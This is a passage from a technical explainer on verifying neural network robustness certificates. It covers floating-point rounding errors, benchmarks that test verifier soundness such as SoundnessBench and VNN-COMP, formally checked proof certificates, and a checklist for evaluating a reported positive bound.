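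Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which rounds them to a fixed number of significant digits. Back-substitution rounds when it computes the hidden limits, the slope and constant of each chord, every sum in the matrix products, and the final minimum over the ball. If rounding makes a chord slightly too low, the chord is no longer an upper bound on its neuron.

Subtracting 0.3 from Score A, for instance, makes the true minimum exactly 0, so the rival ties with the correct class at the centre and the property fails. But in 64-bit double precision, 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.3 evaluates to about 5.6 × 10^−17, which is positive. The error arises because neither 0.8 nor 0.3 has an exact binary form. With fractions, the checker computes 4/5 − 1/2 − 3/10 as exactly 0 and correctly rejects the claim.

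Rounding errors in large networks can be much bigger. In single precision (32-bit), one operation has a relative error of up to 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. A sum of 3,072 products, one for each value in a small colour photograph, can therefore be wrong by about 0.00018 times the sum of its terms' absolute values. If that sum is 50, the worst-case error is about 0.009, and later layers can magnify it. Errors partly cancel in practice, but a bound of 0.001 from such a calculation is suspect until someone recomputes it more carefully.

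One remedy is outward rounding, in which the program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The result is a valid but slightly looser bound for the exact network. Exact fractions avoid rounding altogether, but they get longer with each multiplication, which slows the computation. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that bounding how far each layer of a photograph classifier can stretch its input took tens of hours with exact fractions, but 19.5 seconds in double precision with the rounding error tracked.

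### Rounding in the network

Even if a bound is computed without error for the network in exact arithmetic, it may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds its intermediate results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which, evaluated from left to right, is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1 in either format, so the result also depends on the order of operations, which parallel hardware may change from one run to the next.

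Murray measured the cost of covering both kinds of rounding with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. The table gives verified accuracy on five image classifiers, where the network runs in the precision named first:

| Data set | Double, analysed in double | Single, analysed in double | Single, analysed in single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% |
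| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

The first column equals the result with no allowance for the network's rounding, so ensuring soundness in double precision lost no certificates. The middle column is optimistic because it omits part of the single-precision error. GPUPoly adds an error term to each product, and these terms build up through the layers. Murray's method instead subtracts one overall error term from the margin. It kept at least 98% of its verified accuracy on four of the networks and 77% on the photograph classifier. But it relies on a single bound on the whole network's sensitivity, which can be looser than the bounds from back-substitution.

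Modelling every floating-point operation exactly is even harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose program verifiers on 912 such problems. In the basic setting, the best tool that gave no wrong answers solved 162. Another solved 371 correctly but got 121 wrong.

Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the tools that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations, but Szász and colleagues count this family of methods among those that correctly bound the exact network. α,β-CROWN runs in ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, so a cautious user can run the search in single precision and recompute the final bound in double precision with outward rounding. This accounts for the verifier's rounding errors, but a network that runs in single precision still needs a separate allowance for its own.

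Rounding can invalidate certificates, as several papers have shown. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) demonstrates this for both complete and incomplete verifiers. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations within the certified radius of unaltered test images. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a case where rounding caused an earlier certifier to compute a sensitivity of zero for a highly sensitive network.

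On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray's search found no image that refuted a certificate at the usual radius. It found violations only at radii of about 10^−8 to 10^−6. When someone had altered the weights to exploit rounding, certificates for some ordinary test images failed at the usual radius, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Rounding therefore matters most when the bound is tiny or the weights come from an untrusted source.

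### Testing the verifier

The simplest test is to attack inputs that the verifier has certified. If an attack succeeds within the perturbation set on the network in use, the certificate is invalid. A stricter test is to run many allowed inputs through the network and check that every hidden value stays within its limits and every margin is at or above the reported bound. For Score A, evaluating the centre of the square would show that any reported bound above 0.3 is wrong. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition tool, ACT, that automates such comparisons.

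These tests can miss rare counterexamples, so Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted some in *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept only the counterexamples that PGD, with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and a second collection of attacks all failed to find. In the remaining 206 cases, any claim of a proof is false.

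With neuron splitting, α,β-CROWN wrongly reported that it had proved all ten planted cases on two networks with average-pooling layers, and so did NeuralSAT. Both use auto_LiRPA, which computed bounds as if a pooling window always moved by its own width. When a window moved by a different distance, the library returned invalid bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. A second verifier's agreement may therefore add little evidence if both verifiers share the code that computes the bounds.

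The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs for 90 to 100% of the planted cases on two vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem with an external solver but did not find the exact cause. No tool falsely reported a proof on the ReLU networks without pooling or attention layers. This is reassuring for the most common kind of network, but the tests cover only small models with at most 75 inputs.

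VNN-COMP's penalty for a wrong answer is 15 times its reward for a correct one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. But when nobody knows the correct answer, a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks avoid this problem because their answers are known in advance. Kaulen and colleagues state that every SoundnessBench case in the 2025 competition had a counterexample. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks.

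The 2026 competition also tightened its rules for counterexamples. Earlier rules allowed small violations of the input limits, so one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample only to a slightly looser one. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to satisfy its limits exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the result cannot count against another tool's proof.

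In the regular track that year, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 properties and had one incorrect result or missing counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such errors, and Vibecheck, the tool written with an AI programming agent, had none. These error counts combine false claims with badly reported counterexamples, so they are only a rough measure of soundness.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Tests can find bugs but cannot show that none are left. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that verifiers can exceed 20,000 lines of code. Proving all of that code correct is usually impractical. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) recommends checking each result with a separate program, which helps only if that program is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees itself.

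Marabou has produced proofs since 2022, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that its built-in checker also used floating point. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote the checker in Imandra, a language in which they could prove it correct. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* presents a proof format that different verifiers can produce and a checking algorithm proved correct.

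*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to α-CROWN and β-CROWN. Its certificate file contains the hidden-layer limits, the linear bounds, the slopes and any split conditions. A checker written in the theorem prover Lean repeats each step and rejects the file if the bounds do not match. On 30 properties of digit classifiers, an external α-CROWN program reported 13 proofs, and calculations inside Lean confirmed 6 of them. The other seven may well be correct, but accepting them requires trusting the external program. The six confirmed proofs also depend on Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's logic cannot be used to reason about.

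A machine-checked proof of a method does not guarantee that a program implementing it is correct. Murray proved his method correct in the theorem prover Rocq, but the certifier he tested is a separate Python program without such a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

### A checklist for a positive bound

- Check the centre, shape and radius of the perturbation set, and decide whether it contains the changes that matter in use.
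- Check the preprocessing. If the program divides pixel values by 0.25 before verification, a radius of 8/255 on the scaled values covers only 2/255 on the original pixels. George and colleagues also warn about changes to padding or data layout during export, so compare the outputs of the verified file and the network in use.
- Make sure there is a positive bound for every rival class, and that the class treated as correct is the true one.
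- Compare the smallest bound with the possible rounding error. Find out which precision the verifier and the network use, and recompute a bound near zero with outward rounding or exact fractions.
- Ask whether the guarantee is deterministic. If it relies on random samples, find out the confidence level and whether the claim covers every allowed input or only most of them.
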